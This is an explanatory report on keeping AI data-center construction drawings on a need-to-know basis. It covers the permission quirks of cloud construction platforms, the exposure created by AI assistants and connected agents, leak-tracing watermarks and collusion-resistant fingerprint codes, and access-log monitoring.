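The total is about $15.3 million, or 20 percent of a $75 million contract, a rough figure from workshops with the project's own managers and consultants. Each average is the midpoint between the lowest and highest cost in the group, and the $1.6 million example is above the highest cost listed for major clashes. The lead author worked at HOCHTIEF ViCon, a German company that sells BIM services and benefits when clash detection looks valuable.

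The estimate also assumes that nobody would have noticed any of the clashes in time without the digital check. Two earlier studies that Chahrour and colleagues review assumed that conventional methods would avoid 33 percent or 75 percent of the cost, which would reduce the saving here to about $10.2 million or $3.8 million. Chahrour and colleagues reject such deductions because conventional coordination had already finished. Another source in their review gives an average cost of only $1,500 per significant clash, or $111,000 for all 74. Rebuilding a tunnel roof costs far more than moving a duct, but estimates this far apart are of little help to a data-center owner setting a budget.

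These figures measure the cost of missing a clash, and none of the 74 clashes happened because an owner had kept a drawing secret. An owner who withholds information but still runs a full check should avoid most of that cost. Withholding would add the cost of staff to prepare the partial models, of false clashes, and of requests for information, the formal questions that builders send to designers. Chahrour and colleagues did not measure those costs separately, and they left the wider cost of delay out of their total.

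Defenders of placeholders can reply that a box of the right size in the right place is enough to prevent most expensive errors. The tunnel project supports this, since its clashes were between structures and pipes or cables, and the checks depended on location. So does a study of two projects, cited by Chahrour and colleagues, which found that design errors were the most common coordination problem and that missing information took the least time to resolve. But those teams could presumably ask for what was missing. If each question has to go through a security manager who is on vacation, a crew may stand idle for a week while it waits for information about one valve.

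Placeholders also cannot reveal mistakes unrelated to space. A box shows that a pump fits in the room, but not that the pump is too weak, that its valve faces the wall, or that it draws power from the same panel as the backup pump. The owner needs at least one engineer who can see the real equipment and check how it works together.

### Whole-facility digital twins

Need-to-know control calls for dividing the design, but companies that build AI data centers are increasingly combining it in one detailed model, called a digital twin. Engineers connect the digital twin to simulations and, once the building is running, to data from its equipment. The chipmaker NVIDIA made a template for such models, the Omniverse DSX Blueprint, generally available in March 2026 and promotes it as a way to combine power, cooling, networking and operations "in one environment" (NVIDIA, 2026).

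Fitting the models together is a large job. NVIDIA's *AI Factories, Built Smarter* estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs nearly 5 billion components and more than 210,000 miles of fiber-optic cable. The systems also affect each other. NVIDIA's *Developing an AI Factory Digital Twin with an Agent-Assisted Workflow* (2026) explains that choosing different computers can change how much equipment a hall needs, where it goes, and how power and cooling reach it. In the workflow it describes, AI agents combine site plans, equipment models, requirements and geographic data into one editable model of the campus.

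Placeholder volumes are enough for a clash check, which needs only size and position, but they are of little use for simulation. A cooling simulation needs the heat from each rack, and an electrical simulation needs the ratings and connections. An owner would most want to remove these details. NVIDIA's *System Architecture* also describes a shared store of simulation results and operating data that AI agents can use. Anyone who gained full access to such a system could probably find the site's weak points by using it to simulate equipment failures.

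The approach is spreading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt scale Omniverse DSX data centers* reports that the blueprint is the basis for a two-gigawatt site in Georgia, built by the data-center company Switch, and the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Gibson's *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (2026) adds that CoreWeave, Firmus, Nscale and Google Cloud plan to adopt the wider DSX platform. Much of this information comes from NVIDIA, which sells the computers for these buildings. Uptime Institute's *Nvidia's vision* (2026) is more cautious, noting that design and operating tools rarely share data today and that the blueprint's value will depend on how many companies use it and how well it performs in practice.

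NVIDIA already makes the geometry of its entire reference design available to developers, covering a 50-acre site with its computer building and supporting equipment. An owner that follows the design closely can therefore keep secret only what differs at its own site, such as the cable routes, the security systems and the location of the model weights.

An owner can use a digital twin without opening it to everyone who works on the building. NVIDIA lets reviewers inspect the model as a video stream without receiving the files, though they can still photograph the screen. Its agents also store design changes in separate layers on top of the original equipment models. An owner might be able to use such layers to divide the information between firms, although whoever combines them would still see the whole. The owner could also give only a few of its own engineers access to the full twin. They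 would run the simulations and send the cooling firm only the water flow and temperature that its pipes must deliver.

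## What cloud construction platforms can restrict

An access matrix has no effect until somebody enters it in the system that holds the drawings. On most large projects that system is a cloud platform, so an owner can follow the matrix only as closely as the platform's settings allow.

Autodesk sold its platform as Autodesk Construction Cloud until March 24, 2026, when it made the platform part of a wider product named Forma. Autodesk's *One Connected Industry Cloud for AECO* lists the new names. For example, the file store Autodesk Docs is now Forma Data Management. The functions did not change, so older instructions may still apply, including some for the earlier product BIM 360. Other widely used platforms include Procore, Oracle's Aconex and Bentley's ProjectWise.

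### Projects, roles and folders

In Forma, a person first has to become a member of the project. Membership alone does not give access to any files, according to *Autodesk Forma Best Practice Part 2* by the reseller IMAGINiT. An administrator also has to grant access to a folder, whether to that person, to a role such as "electrical engineer", or to a whole company. Autodesk explains that people with no permission for a folder cannot see that it exists.

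The permissions range from viewing to full control. Autodesk's *Folder Permissions*, written for BIM 360, lists separate levels for "view only" and "view and download", and an upload-only level for firms that should deliver files without seeing anyone else's. The highest level, folder control, lets its holder add project members and change permissions, so an owner who gives it to the general contractor also gives the contractor some control over who can access the files.

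Granting access by company saves work, but it also gives access to everyone the company later adds to the project. The owner can't make an exception by giving one person a lower permission, because the highest permission applies. If the electrical firm may download a folder and the owner gives one of its temporary workers view-only access, the worker can still download it.

Subfolders cause a similar problem because they inherit the permissions of the folder above, and under the BIM 360 rule an administrator can make them more open but not stricter. Suppose the two-hall site has an "Electrical" folder that the cooling firm may open to find the power supply for each pump. If an engineer puts the full one-line diagram in a subfolder called "Restricted", the cooling firm can open that too. In *Decrease permission levels at a sub-folder with inherited permissions*, a user posting as Rana_HamedEREMS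 asked Autodesk for a way to break the inheritance. Autodesk's *Member Folder Permissions*, a newer page for Forma, describes subfolder permissions as "inherited or overwritten", which leaves it unclear whether the old limit remains. The owner can avoid the problem by putting the restricted folder beside the general one instead of inside it.

Trimble Connect, another construction platform, is more flexible. According to Trimble's *Folder Permissions*, a subfolder can have different permissions from its parent folder, and someone without access to a folder also cannot see saved views or tasks made from its files.

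Design software can force an owner to open more folders than the matrix allows. Civil 3D, Autodesk's program for roads and site utilities, lets one drawing refer to data in another. In 2022, Autodesk instructed project administrators to give users download rights to the root folders above the referenced files. If subfolders inherit those rights, users could open everything else under the same root. An Autodesk training video says that an engineer who links one Revit building model to another also needs download rights. View-only access therefore suits people who read drawings, such as code officials, better than the engineers who produce them.

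Settings can also change without anyone deciding to change the matrix. Forma's design-team tool has its own permissions, which can overwrite those in the file store, for example when somebody creates a new team. Since May 2026, Autodesk has let administrators save company permissions in a project template and copy them into each new project. An owner who reuses the first data center's project template for a second could give the old cooling firm access before deciding whether to hire it again.

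### Procore, Aconex and ProjectWise

Procore assigns each person a level of access to each tool, and the choice of tool makes a large difference to need-to-know control.

| Procore tool | How the owner limits reading | What a permitted reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | By admitting people to the tool | View, print and download published drawings |
| Documents | By making a file or folder private and naming its readers | View and download the files |
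| Document Management | By rules based on a document's type, status or other attributes | View and download matching documents |

Procore's Drawings tool is the least suitable for a divided design. Procore's *Permissions* table for the tool shows that even read-only members can download drawings. The finer permissions listed in Procore's *What granular permissions are available for the project's Drawings tool?* cover only uploading and reviewing, so the owner cannot use them to show the electrician 20 sheets and withhold the other 200.

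A private folder in the Documents tool is better because its owner can select readers by name, as Procore's *Manage Permissions for Files and Folders in the Project Level Documents Tool* describes, though tool administrators and anyone with a general permission for private files can also open it. A reader of one private file needs access to its folder, and that access extends to everything else in the folder, so sensitive drawings for different firms need separate folders.

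Procore's Document Management tool comes closest to an access matrix. According to *How do permissions work in the Document Management tool?*, an administrator can create a group for each role or firm and let it read only documents with certain attributes. Company administrators get no automatic access to these documents, which is rare and useful, but the tool's administrators can see every file in its upload area. Procore offers the tool in Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, but not yet to American accounts.

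Rules based on attributes depend on correct labels. If a designer labels a camera plan "architectural", everyone who may read architectural drawings can read it too. In May, Procore (2026) released an update that automatically applies a document's labels to its later revisions. This keeps correct labels from being lost, but it can also leave a wrong label in place for months.

In Aconex, each organization has its own document register, and other firms receive a document only when the organization sends it to them. An owner can follow need-to-know by sending each firm only its own package. The firm can then forward those documents from its own register to its subcontractors, so the owner needs contract terms on forwarding.

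ProjectWise is mainly for engineering teams that share large design files. Its administrators can set access by folder, by document and by stage of work. For example, a draft might be open only to the electrical engineers until they approve it, and then to the installer as well. These settings help only if someone keeps them up to date.

All these platforms require a project administrator. On many building projects, the administrator is the general contractor, which may also pay for the platform. An owner who wants to keep a drawing from the contractor has to hold the administrator's account itself or store the drawing elsewhere.

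### One electrical drawing on its way to a tablet

Suppose sheet E-12 shows the part of the one-line diagram around the distribution panels in Hall A of the two-hall site. The electrical crew in Hall A needs the sheet, and no other trade does. The owner uses Forma and has given the crew's firm its own folder.

If an engineer uploads a drawing sheet to the general "For construction" folder, every firm with access to that folder can immediately open it. Moving the file later does not recover copies that people have already downloaded.

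The design team then reviews and approves the sheet. In March 2026, to help teams share their work, Autodesk began letting approvers notify additional project members of a finished review so that those members can see the approved information (Autodesk, 2026). An approver trying to help could include the cooling firm, although the owner left that firm off the list for E-12.

The crew's foreman now asks a colleague to send the sheet. Forma can create a public link that works for anyone who has it, including people outside the project. Once an administrator switches this feature on, any member with download rights can create links. They can last up to 365 days, according to Autodesk's *Share Files and Folders with Anyone with the Link*. The sender can also set the link to open the latest version, so someone who receives a forwarded link to E-12 in March could use it in November to download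 a revision from October.

When public links are off, users can't send a full-size sheet from the mobile app, even to another project member, according to IMAGINiT's *Unable to Share Sheets from the Forma Mobile App*. A crew that can't share sheets on site will probably complain, and an administrator's quickest fix is to allow public links for the whole project. It would be safer to tell crew members where to find the sheet in the app.

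Procore requires people to log in to open files from emails or exported documents, unless a company administrator removes the requirement. Procore warns that access without a login is anonymous and leaves no entry in its audit logs, and that restoring the requirement does not affect files already shared. Its Drawings and Documents tools also let standard members email files, and the owner cannot control what recipients do with them.

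When the foreman opens E-12 on a tablet, the app can store a copy for offline use, since concrete buildings often have no signal inside. Autodesk's *Sync and Download Files* describes options to download a whole project at once and to keep the files on external storage. It also describes a "For the Field" folder, and E-12 should not go there because any member with view permission can download the folder's files to a phone or tablet. Procore's mobile app works similarly, and Procore's *Sync Drawings by Discipline* describes how to download all the drawings of one discipline together.

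A lost tablet may then hold hundreds of sheets. Some software for other industries handles this better. The legal document platform Relativity deletes offline files from a device when an administrator removes the user's access or when the user has not logged in for 30 days. A data-center owner can check how a construction app behaves by taking a tablet offline, removing its user from the project, and trying to open E-12 before and after the tablet reconnects. Even if the app deletes its own files, a PDF that the foreman had saved elsewhere would remain.

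In May 2026 Autodesk expanded a programming interface so that teams can export up to 1,000 published sheets as one PDF. Forma's Bridge tool copies files to other projects and can do this automatically when a folder changes. If the general contractor uses it to copy the electrical folder into its own project, the contractor's administrators presumably decide who can read the copy.

The foreman may also connect another company's program to the project. A connected app gets files through the platform's programming interface, and the owner has to trust both the app and the interface to apply the permissions. On May 28, Autodesk announced in *Forma API* (2026) that one of its interfaces "now enforces" user permissions when an app requests linked Revit models. This clearly implies that an app could previously obtain a linked model that its user had no right to open. The announcement reports no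 misuse, but someone with permission to open the architect's model could perhaps have used the flaw to get the electrical model linked to it, even if the owner had set every folder's permissions correctly.

Finally, the foreman leaves for a competitor. The owner may not hear about it, because the foreman works for a subcontractor. According to Autodesk's instructions, only administrators can remove another member, so someone at the electrical firm has to report the departure and an administrator has to act on it. Autodesk says members have also been able to leave a project themselves since July 2026, but a person who wants to keep reading the drawings is unlikely to do so. The owner could require each firm to confirm its list of users every month, and could remove anyone the firm does not confirm.

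### Whole files and single objects

These permissions control access to files, documents and the folders or tools that contain them, but not to individual objects within a building model. If the electrical model contains both the panels in Hall A and the power supply to the security control room, anyone who can open the file can see both.

Forma's Search Sets are saved searches that select objects with shared properties, such as every pump of a certain type. They make a large model easier to read, but the other objects remain in the file. According to Procore's *Permissions* table for its Documents tool, a member with read-only access to both that tool and the Models tool can export the data attached to a model's objects separately from the model.

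Clash checks need particular care because teams compare models from several firms in a shared Forma coordination space. The space is built on folders in the file store, and Autodesk's *Managing members and permissions for Model Coordination* explains that everyone with access to the folder also has access to the space. If the owner gives every firm access to one coordination folder, they can all see the combined model. An owner who wants to run the check alone needs a folder that only its own staff can open.

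Autodesk has begun to store information in units smaller than a file. Its Datasets, introduced in March 2026, can contain properties, geometry or analysis results, and users manage them alongside ordinary files. An owner might use one to send a pump's dimensions without the rest of the mechanical model. Autodesk presents Datasets as a way to move information between programs with less manual work, so the owner would still have to choose what goes into each one and check who receives it.

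For now, an owner who wants need-to-know control inside a model has to make a separate, filtered copy for each firm. If eight firms each receive a new copy every week, the owner's staff have to produce and check 416 copies a year. Software can do the filtering, but a mistake in one filter could put the same restricted object into a firm's copy every week.

### The platform company and its AI assistant

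Most access matrices leave out another group of readers, the companies that run the platform. Encryption protects a drawing while it travels to the platform and is stored there. But the platform has to decrypt the drawing to display it in a browser, so its software can read the contents, and some of the platform company's engineers could probably get access too. The company may also rent its servers from a hosting provider, which then controls the machines that decrypt the drawing.

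Forma can extract sheet numbers, titles and dates from drawings, and a test version released in July 2026 uses AI to find the outlines of rooms and areas on them. These functions save the project team a lot of typing, but they would not work if the platform could handle only encrypted files.

Storing data in a particular country can help an owner meet rules on where files may be kept, but it does not end these readers' access. Procore announced a British data zone for the common data environment it launched in June 2026, with a European one to follow, but Procore still runs the service. At the time, it was still aiming to get Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security, by the end of the year.

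AI assistants raise the problem of aggregation again. Autodesk Assistant can answer questions about a project, and the feature that reads project data left testing in March 2026. According to Autodesk, during testing in 2025 the feature covered requests for information, specifications, schedules, change orders and similar records. Autodesk compares it to a project manager who pulls together information from different teams.

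Autodesk makes access to the assistant depend on the user's permissions. If those limits work, the assistant should not give the cooling firm a document it could not open itself. But the assistant can make the documents a firm does have much more revealing. An employee of the general contractor could ask which open questions concern the backup power supply and get an answer in a minute instead of after days of reading. Some of those open questions might describe details that the owner removed from the drawings, because a worker who finds an undocumented cable has to describe it to ask about it.

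Conversations with the assistant are also records. Autodesk says in the help for one of its water-engineering programs that it stores the assistant's chat history in the cloud and makes it available in every product that supports the assistant. If a user asks about sheet E-12 and later loses access to it, the answer might remain in the old conversation. On the same help page, Autodesk cites its certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The certificate concerns how the company runs its AI work and does not guarantee that an assistant will keep two contractors' information apart.

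Linking an AI assistant from another company to a construction platform gives that company's system access to project files. Nomic's *Autodesk Forma* describes an AI agent that automatically receives all the files in a linked Forma project, including new ones as people add them. Nomic identifies users by email address and shows them only the files they may open in Forma. But Nomic's own system still receives every file, so a break-in at Nomic could expose drawings that no single user of the agent was allowed to see.

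An owner can reduce this exposure by switching off assistants and connected apps for the restricted folders, if the platform allows it, or by keeping the restricted drawings in a separate project that has neither. Replacing room and equipment names with codes also helps, because the platform company then receives the codes but not the list of what they mean.

### What FedRAMP covers

The US government checks cloud services mainly through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. A cloud company documents its security measures, an independent assessor normally tests them, and the government decides whether to authorize the service. The company must then keep monitoring the service and fixing flaws. The traditional authorization levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do.

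A FedRAMP authorization covers a specific service, not everything the company sells. A company may run separate government and commercial editions of its platform, with only the government edition authorized. Connected apps and new AI functions can also fall outside the authorization. Buyers should look up the exact product, edition and level in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the government's public list, on the day they choose a platform. A seller's claim that it "has FedRAMP" doesn't identify which service is authorized, and a service listed as "in process" is not yet authorized.

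FedRAMP authorization would give the owner of the two-hall site some assurance that the platform company encrypts files, controls its administrators and watches for attacks. It would not show whether the owner had put E-12 in the right folder. An authorized platform will give a drawing to any contractor the owner's settings allow, and the authorization does not cover the copy on that contractor's tablet.

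On federal projects, GSA's 2026 guide for contractors may require a contractor that stores controlled unclassified information to show that its own computers are secure enough. A FedRAMP-authorized platform can help meet the cloud part of that requirement, but the laptops that download the files still need protection. The owner of a private data center with no government work can choose a platform without FedRAMP authorization, and some owners may prefer one with better folder controls.

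### Alternatives to a shared cloud platform

An owner can keep the most sensitive drawings out of the cloud by running the document system on its own servers. ProjectWise, for example, has long been available this way. The platform company and hosting provider then no longer hold the files, and the owner can block connections to outside apps. But the owner has to repair security flaws, make backups and keep the system running at night and on weekends, and its own administrators can read everything. A technology company that already protects sensitive systems could do this well, while a property developer with three IT staff might be safer with a good cloud service.

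A view-only remote desktop restricts what users can take away. The drawing stays on a computer that the owner controls, and the user's screen receives only video of it. The owner can block copying, printing and file transfers. An engineer can still work on a model, including one that needs download rights in Forma, because the program and the files are both on the owner's computer. This suits designers at a desk with a fast connection, but it is much less useful to an electrician in a hall with no signal. It also can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

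A supervised reading room also keeps phones away from the drawings, because visitors leave their devices outside. They study the drawings on paper or on a computer with no network connection while an employee watches, and the owner decides which notes they may take with them. Visitors can still remember what they saw, and an experienced engineer could probably sketch the main parts of a one-line diagram an hour later.

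Reading rooms work best when few people need a drawing for a short time. Suppose the owner provides four desks and two sessions a day, enough for eight visits daily. If all 65 firms bidding on the two-hall site needed two visits each, the 130 visits would take more than 16 working days. If only the five general contractors needed to see the full one-line diagram, their ten visits would fit into two days. The other 60 firms could price their work from the reduced bid set.

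| Method | Who can read the whole collection | Main way that copies get out | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Project administrators, the platform company and possibly its host | Downloads, links and tablets | Ordinary drawings and site work |
| Owner-hosted system | The owner's administrators | Downloads and tablets | Owners with a strong computer staff |
| Remote desktop | The owner's administrators | Photographs of the screen | Design and model coordination |
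| Reading room | The employees who run it | Notes and memory | Short reviews of a few very sensitive drawings |

An owner can combine these methods according to how sensitive each drawing or model is. The two-hall site could keep ordinary floor plans and E-12 on a cloud platform, let the security designer work on the camera model by remote desktop, and show the full one-line diagram to the commissioning firm in a reading room while it plans its tests. During the tests, the firm's engineers will need the diagram beside the switchgear, so the owner could give them numbered paper copies each morning and collect and count them each evening. This is slow, but it does not depend on tablets.

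## Tracing leaks with watermarks and access logs

Platform permissions no longer control a drawing once someone has copied it. *Lime* (2014), a paper on tracing leaked data, finds the same limit in access controls generally. If a copy leaks, the owner can still try to trace it through a watermark in the file or the platform's log of who opened it.

### Visible watermarks and hidden fingerprints

A visible watermark is text or a pattern across the sheet, such as "Issued to Hall A electrical crew, copy 14". It mainly deters leaks, because a worker who sees it knows that a forwarded copy would identify the crew. But a thief can also see it, and can crop it out or delete it with a PDF editor.

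A fingerprint is a hidden mark that is different for each recipient. The owner records each recipient's mark. If a copy leaks, the owner extracts the mark and looks up the recipient. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) describes a similar technique called a barium meal, in which investigators give each suspected leaker a different version of classified information and see which version the newspapers print.

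Some products sold as watermarks only show who made a file. CAD Studio's *DWGsign*, an add-on for the drawing program AutoCAD, hides a permanent signature containing the author's name in a drawing. Every recipient's copy has the same signature, so it cannot show who leaked the file.

A fingerprint is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If 1,500 people have accounts on the two-hall site's cloud platform, 11 bits are enough to give each person a different fingerprint, because 11 bits have 2,048 combinations. The owner needs a longer fingerprint if some bits may get damaged or if recipients may work together to remove them.

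A watermark identifies a copy, which many people may have handled. If the owner marks sheet E-12 once for the electrical firm and the firm passes it to 40 workers, the owner can trace a leaked copy only to the firm. To trace the leak to one worker, the owner would need software that puts a different watermark on each account's copy.

### Where to hide a mark

A PDF places letters and lines by their coordinates. Software can store a bit by moving a room label slightly left for 0 or right for 1, or by choosing between two nearly identical shapes for a letter. It can also write the recipient's name in the file's properties, though a careful thief would check those first.

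CAD drawings store lines as the coordinates of their end points, usually with far more precision than anyone can build to. Peng (2023) describes a method for two-dimensional engineering drawings that hides a mark by moving these points slightly. The method measures the points' positions in a way that is unaffected by rotating the whole drawing or reordering the points. It is also reversible, so the owner can restore the exact original, as could a thief who learned how to reverse it.

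The order in which a file lists its objects can also serve as a mark. Reordering separate lines normally doesn't change how the drawing looks. Seven lines can be listed in 5,040 different orders, enough to give each of 1,500 recipients a unique one. But a program may sort the objects when it saves the file, which would erase the mark.

*Robust Watermarking Algorithm for Building Information Modeling* (2023) uses geometry and data fields together to watermark models made with Revit, Autodesk's building design program. For an element that can move, the software finds the center of the box around it and reads one chosen decimal place of the center's position. An even digit means 0 and an odd digit means 1. For example, if a wall's center is 12.3456 meters from the origin and the fourth decimal place carries the mark, the wall stores a 0. To store a 1, the software moves the wall a tenth of a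 millimeter, to 12.3457.

Some elements cannot move without disturbing their neighbors. For these, the software adds an invisible text character to a data field to store a 1 and leaves the field unchanged to store a 0. It stores each bit in several elements, and the owner reads the mark by taking the majority value for each bit.

### Which marks survive

The researchers tested this method on three Revit models with a 288-bit mark. The largest shift was about 0.22 mm, and the files grew by less than 0.15 percent. They then altered the models and counted how many bits they could still read correctly.

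| Change to the model | Bits still correct |
|---|---|
| Moving the whole model | More than 95 percent |
| Deleting or adding elements, up to 60 percent | At least 89 percent |
| Separating it into a geometry file and a text file | More than 98 percent |
| Showing less detail | All |

They counted a reading as successful if more than 75 percent of the bits were correct. If each recipient had a random 288-bit fingerprint, an innocent recipient's mark would match about 144 bits by chance and would almost never match the 216 bits that make up 75 percent. The method should therefore be able to identify a single leaker even from a badly damaged copy. The researchers did not test this, because they used one mark to prove ownership instead of giving each recipient a different one.

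Rotating a model changes the coordinates of every element, which can break a watermark that depends on them. *Zero watermarking algorithm for BIM data* describes a method that survives rotation and format conversion. The method calculates a mark from the model's existing geometry without changing the file. Every recipient therefore has the same file, so the method can help prove ownership but cannot trace a leak.

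Someone who suspects a hidden mark also has easier options than rotation. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest millimeter would remove shifts of a tenth of a millimeter, and a short program could delete the invisible characters. The 2023 tests did not include rounding, deleting characters or printing.

Printing would almost certainly destroy the coordinate marks. At a scale of 1:100, a shift of 0.22 mm becomes 0.0022 mm on paper, while a printer with 600 dots per inch places its dots 0.042 mm apart. To survive printing, a mark has to be large enough to see on the sheet, such as a label moved by half a millimeter. The table compares the main kinds of mark. Only the results for the building model come from experiments, and the rest is based on how the files work.

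| Mark | Conversion to another format | Cropping | Printing | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name across the sheet | Usually survives | Survives if repeated | Survives | Lost |
| Moved labels | Usually survive | Survive in the part kept | Survive if the shift is large enough | Lost |
| Tiny coordinate shifts | Often survive | Survive if repeated | Lost | Lost |
| Order of objects | Often lost | Partly lost | Lost | Lost |
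| Invisible characters | Survive if the data is kept | Survive if repeated | Lost | Lost |
| Different equipment codes | Survive | Survive in the part kept | Survive | Survive if copied |

Equipment codes are the only mark in the table that can survive redrawing, so an owner who already gives each package its own codes has a crude way to trace leaks. If a leaked sketch of the cooling system labels a pump with the code from the commissioning firm's package, the owner can start by questioning that firm. Changing real information, such as a pipe size, would be a bad idea because it might identify a thief but might also lead a crew to install the wrong pipe.

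### When recipients compare copies

Recipients who compare their copies can find the places where the marks differ. This is called collusion. Suppose three recipients have eight-bit fingerprints:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipient B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipient C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
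| Their combined copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Their files differ at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. At each of these positions, the three use the version that two of them have. The combined copy matches none of their fingerprints, but it could exactly match the fingerprint of an innocent fourth recipient. Blayer and Tassa warn of this danger in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*.

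At positions 1, 3, 6 and 8, the three copies are identical, so the colluders can't tell that a mark is there. Research on this problem usually relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011, *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*). With enough positions, the parts they couldn't change and the choices they made elsewhere will point to at least one of them.

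### How long a fingerprint has to be

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) showed how to make such a code with random bits. For each position, the owner secretly picks a probability, usually near 0 or 1, and sets each recipient's bit to 1 with that probability.

When a copy leaks, the owner scores every recipient at the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. If the probability of a 1 at a position is p, a recipient with a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a recipient with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.1, a 1 gains 3 points and a 0 loses a third of a point, so sharing a rare mark with the leaked copy raises a score sharply. An innocent recipient averages zero (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0), while the colluders' scores tend to grow with each position. The owner accuses anyone whose score passes a set threshold.

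The length of Tardos's code is

m = 100 c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here m is the number of bits in each fingerprint, c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, and ε (epsilon) is the highest acceptable chance of accusing one particular innocent recipient. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose the owner wants to withstand three colluders and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a given innocent person. Then ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and m = 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. If each sheet can hold 100 bits, the owner needs 126 sheets. The chance that none of the three colluders reaches the threshold is below about 1 in 30,000.

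But with 1,500 recipients, the risk of accusing at least one innocent person could be as high as 0.15 percent. To reduce that risk to one in a million, the owner must divide ε by 1,500. The logarithm then rounds up to 22, and the code needs 19,800 bits, or 198 sheets. The number of colluders matters much more than the number of recipients, because doubling c from three to six makes the code four times as long.

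Tardos also proved that, at reasonable error rates, no code could be shorter by more than a constant factor, so later researchers tried to reduce the factor of 100. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about five times shorter could achieve typical error rates. Laarhoven and de Weger replaced the 100 with 23.79 and proved that the shorter code still works. Their version also scores the positions where the leaked copy has a 0, so it gets more evidence from each bit. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a factor below 8 was usually enough.

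A code for a small, fixed number of colluders can be shorter still. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) describes a tracing method that looks for individuals with high scores and for groups of three recipients who could have produced the leaked copy together. With 1,500 recipients there are about 561 million groups of three, few enough for a computer to check.

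The table gives the lengths for 1,500 recipients, three colluders and a total risk of one in a million.

| Code | Bits | Sheets at 100 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 19,800 | 198 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 4,524 | 46 |
| Nuida | 288 | 3 |

Nuida's code makes tracing practical for quite small packages, and its 288 bits are as many as the researchers hid in each Revit model. But its guarantee holds only if no more than three people collude. For larger groups, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), better ways of reading the mark have reduced the code length to about 2c² ln n, where c is the number of colluders and n is the number of recipients.

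Need-to-know makes the long codes harder to use. If a crew receives only ten sheets, its copy can carry at most 1,000 bits, and two firms with different packages may have only a few sheets in common. The marking assumption is also doubtful for drawings, because colluders can erase marks they never found by rounding every coordinate. The guarantee then no longer applies unless the owner adds some protection against lost bits.

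Many owners may not need to plan for collusion. *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (2017) describes it as a smaller concern for leaked databases because one user is usually responsible. Nuida likewise thinks that people the distributor knows, such as employees with a company's secret documents, would struggle to form a large group in secret. But a state-backed attacker could steal copies of the same sheet from three small firms that know nothing about each other. If the colluders all work for one firm, identifying any one of them still leads the owner to that firm.

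### What access logs record

A log of who opened, downloaded, changed or shared each file can narrow the list of suspects even if the file has no hidden mark. If only four accounts have downloaded E-12, the owner can question the holders of those accounts first.

Construction platforms record different events. PlanRadar, a platform for managing construction sites, logs both views and downloads. According to a guide from ODOT, an American state transportation department, the audit trail in ProjectWise records when a file is viewed, checked out or copied out. Procore's *How do I know if someone has downloaded a file?* describes a log of who downloaded each file and when, which only the tool's administrators can see. The file activity tab in Procore's *Documents* lists versions, downloads, emails and changes, but not views. If E-12 leaked from a photograph of a screen, the owner could not use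 that tab to find everyone who had opened the sheet.

Autodesk's *Activities Tracked in Activity Log* lists several actions that matter for a leak, including exporting a sheet, creating a public link to it, and giving a person or company access to a folder. IMAGINiT's *ACC New Feature* (2025) reports that Autodesk expanded the log that September to cover more tools and kinds of action.

The period the log covers is more of a problem. According to Autodesk's *Activity Log FAQs*, administrators see the last 31 days by default and can go back no further than 12 months. A large data center can take longer than that to build, and a drawing may leak years after somebody downloaded it, so the owner should save the log regularly. That may take some work, because the FAQs, part of which date from a public test version, state that users cannot yet export it. In the older BIM 360, administrators could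 have the log emailed to them as a data file (Smith, 2026, *Forma New Feature Highlights*).

Logs can also miss downloads. On Autodesk's forum, a user posting as grzpat88 complained that the BIM 360 log left out files downloaded through Desktop Connector, a program for opening project files from one's own computer. Autodesk may have fixed this since. Oracle's *Who Has Viewed an Item?* (2025) describes a similar gap in Submittal Exchange, a system for reviewing construction documents, where the download history is blank if someone opened the item from an emailed link. An owner can check for such gaps by downloading a harmless test sheet through the browser, the mobile app, a public link and any desktop program, then looking for each download in the log.

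Even a complete log identifies only an account, not the person using it. Crews may share a tablet or a password, and anyone using a stolen password appears in the log under the victim's name.

### Alerts on unusual downloads

Nobody can read every log entry for 1,500 accounts, so the owner may want software that flags unusual activity. A simple rule might flag anyone who downloads more than 200 sheets in an hour. That would catch a thief who copies the whole project, but it would also flag a foreman who loads a tablet for offline use, and it would miss someone who takes only the full one-line diagram.

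Even very accurate detection software will mostly flag honest people, because there are so many more of them. Suppose one of the 1,500 account holders is dishonest, and the software detects dishonest behavior 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users. It will probably catch the dishonest person, but it will also flag about 15 of the 1,499 honest ones, so only about one alert in 16 will be correct. If the software runs a fresh check on everyone each month and the dishonest person is active in only one month, it will produce about 180 false alarms that year and one correct alert.

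In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe a system that Google has used since 2018 to look for dishonest employees and stolen accounts. They calculate that even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 alerts a day from 10 million events.

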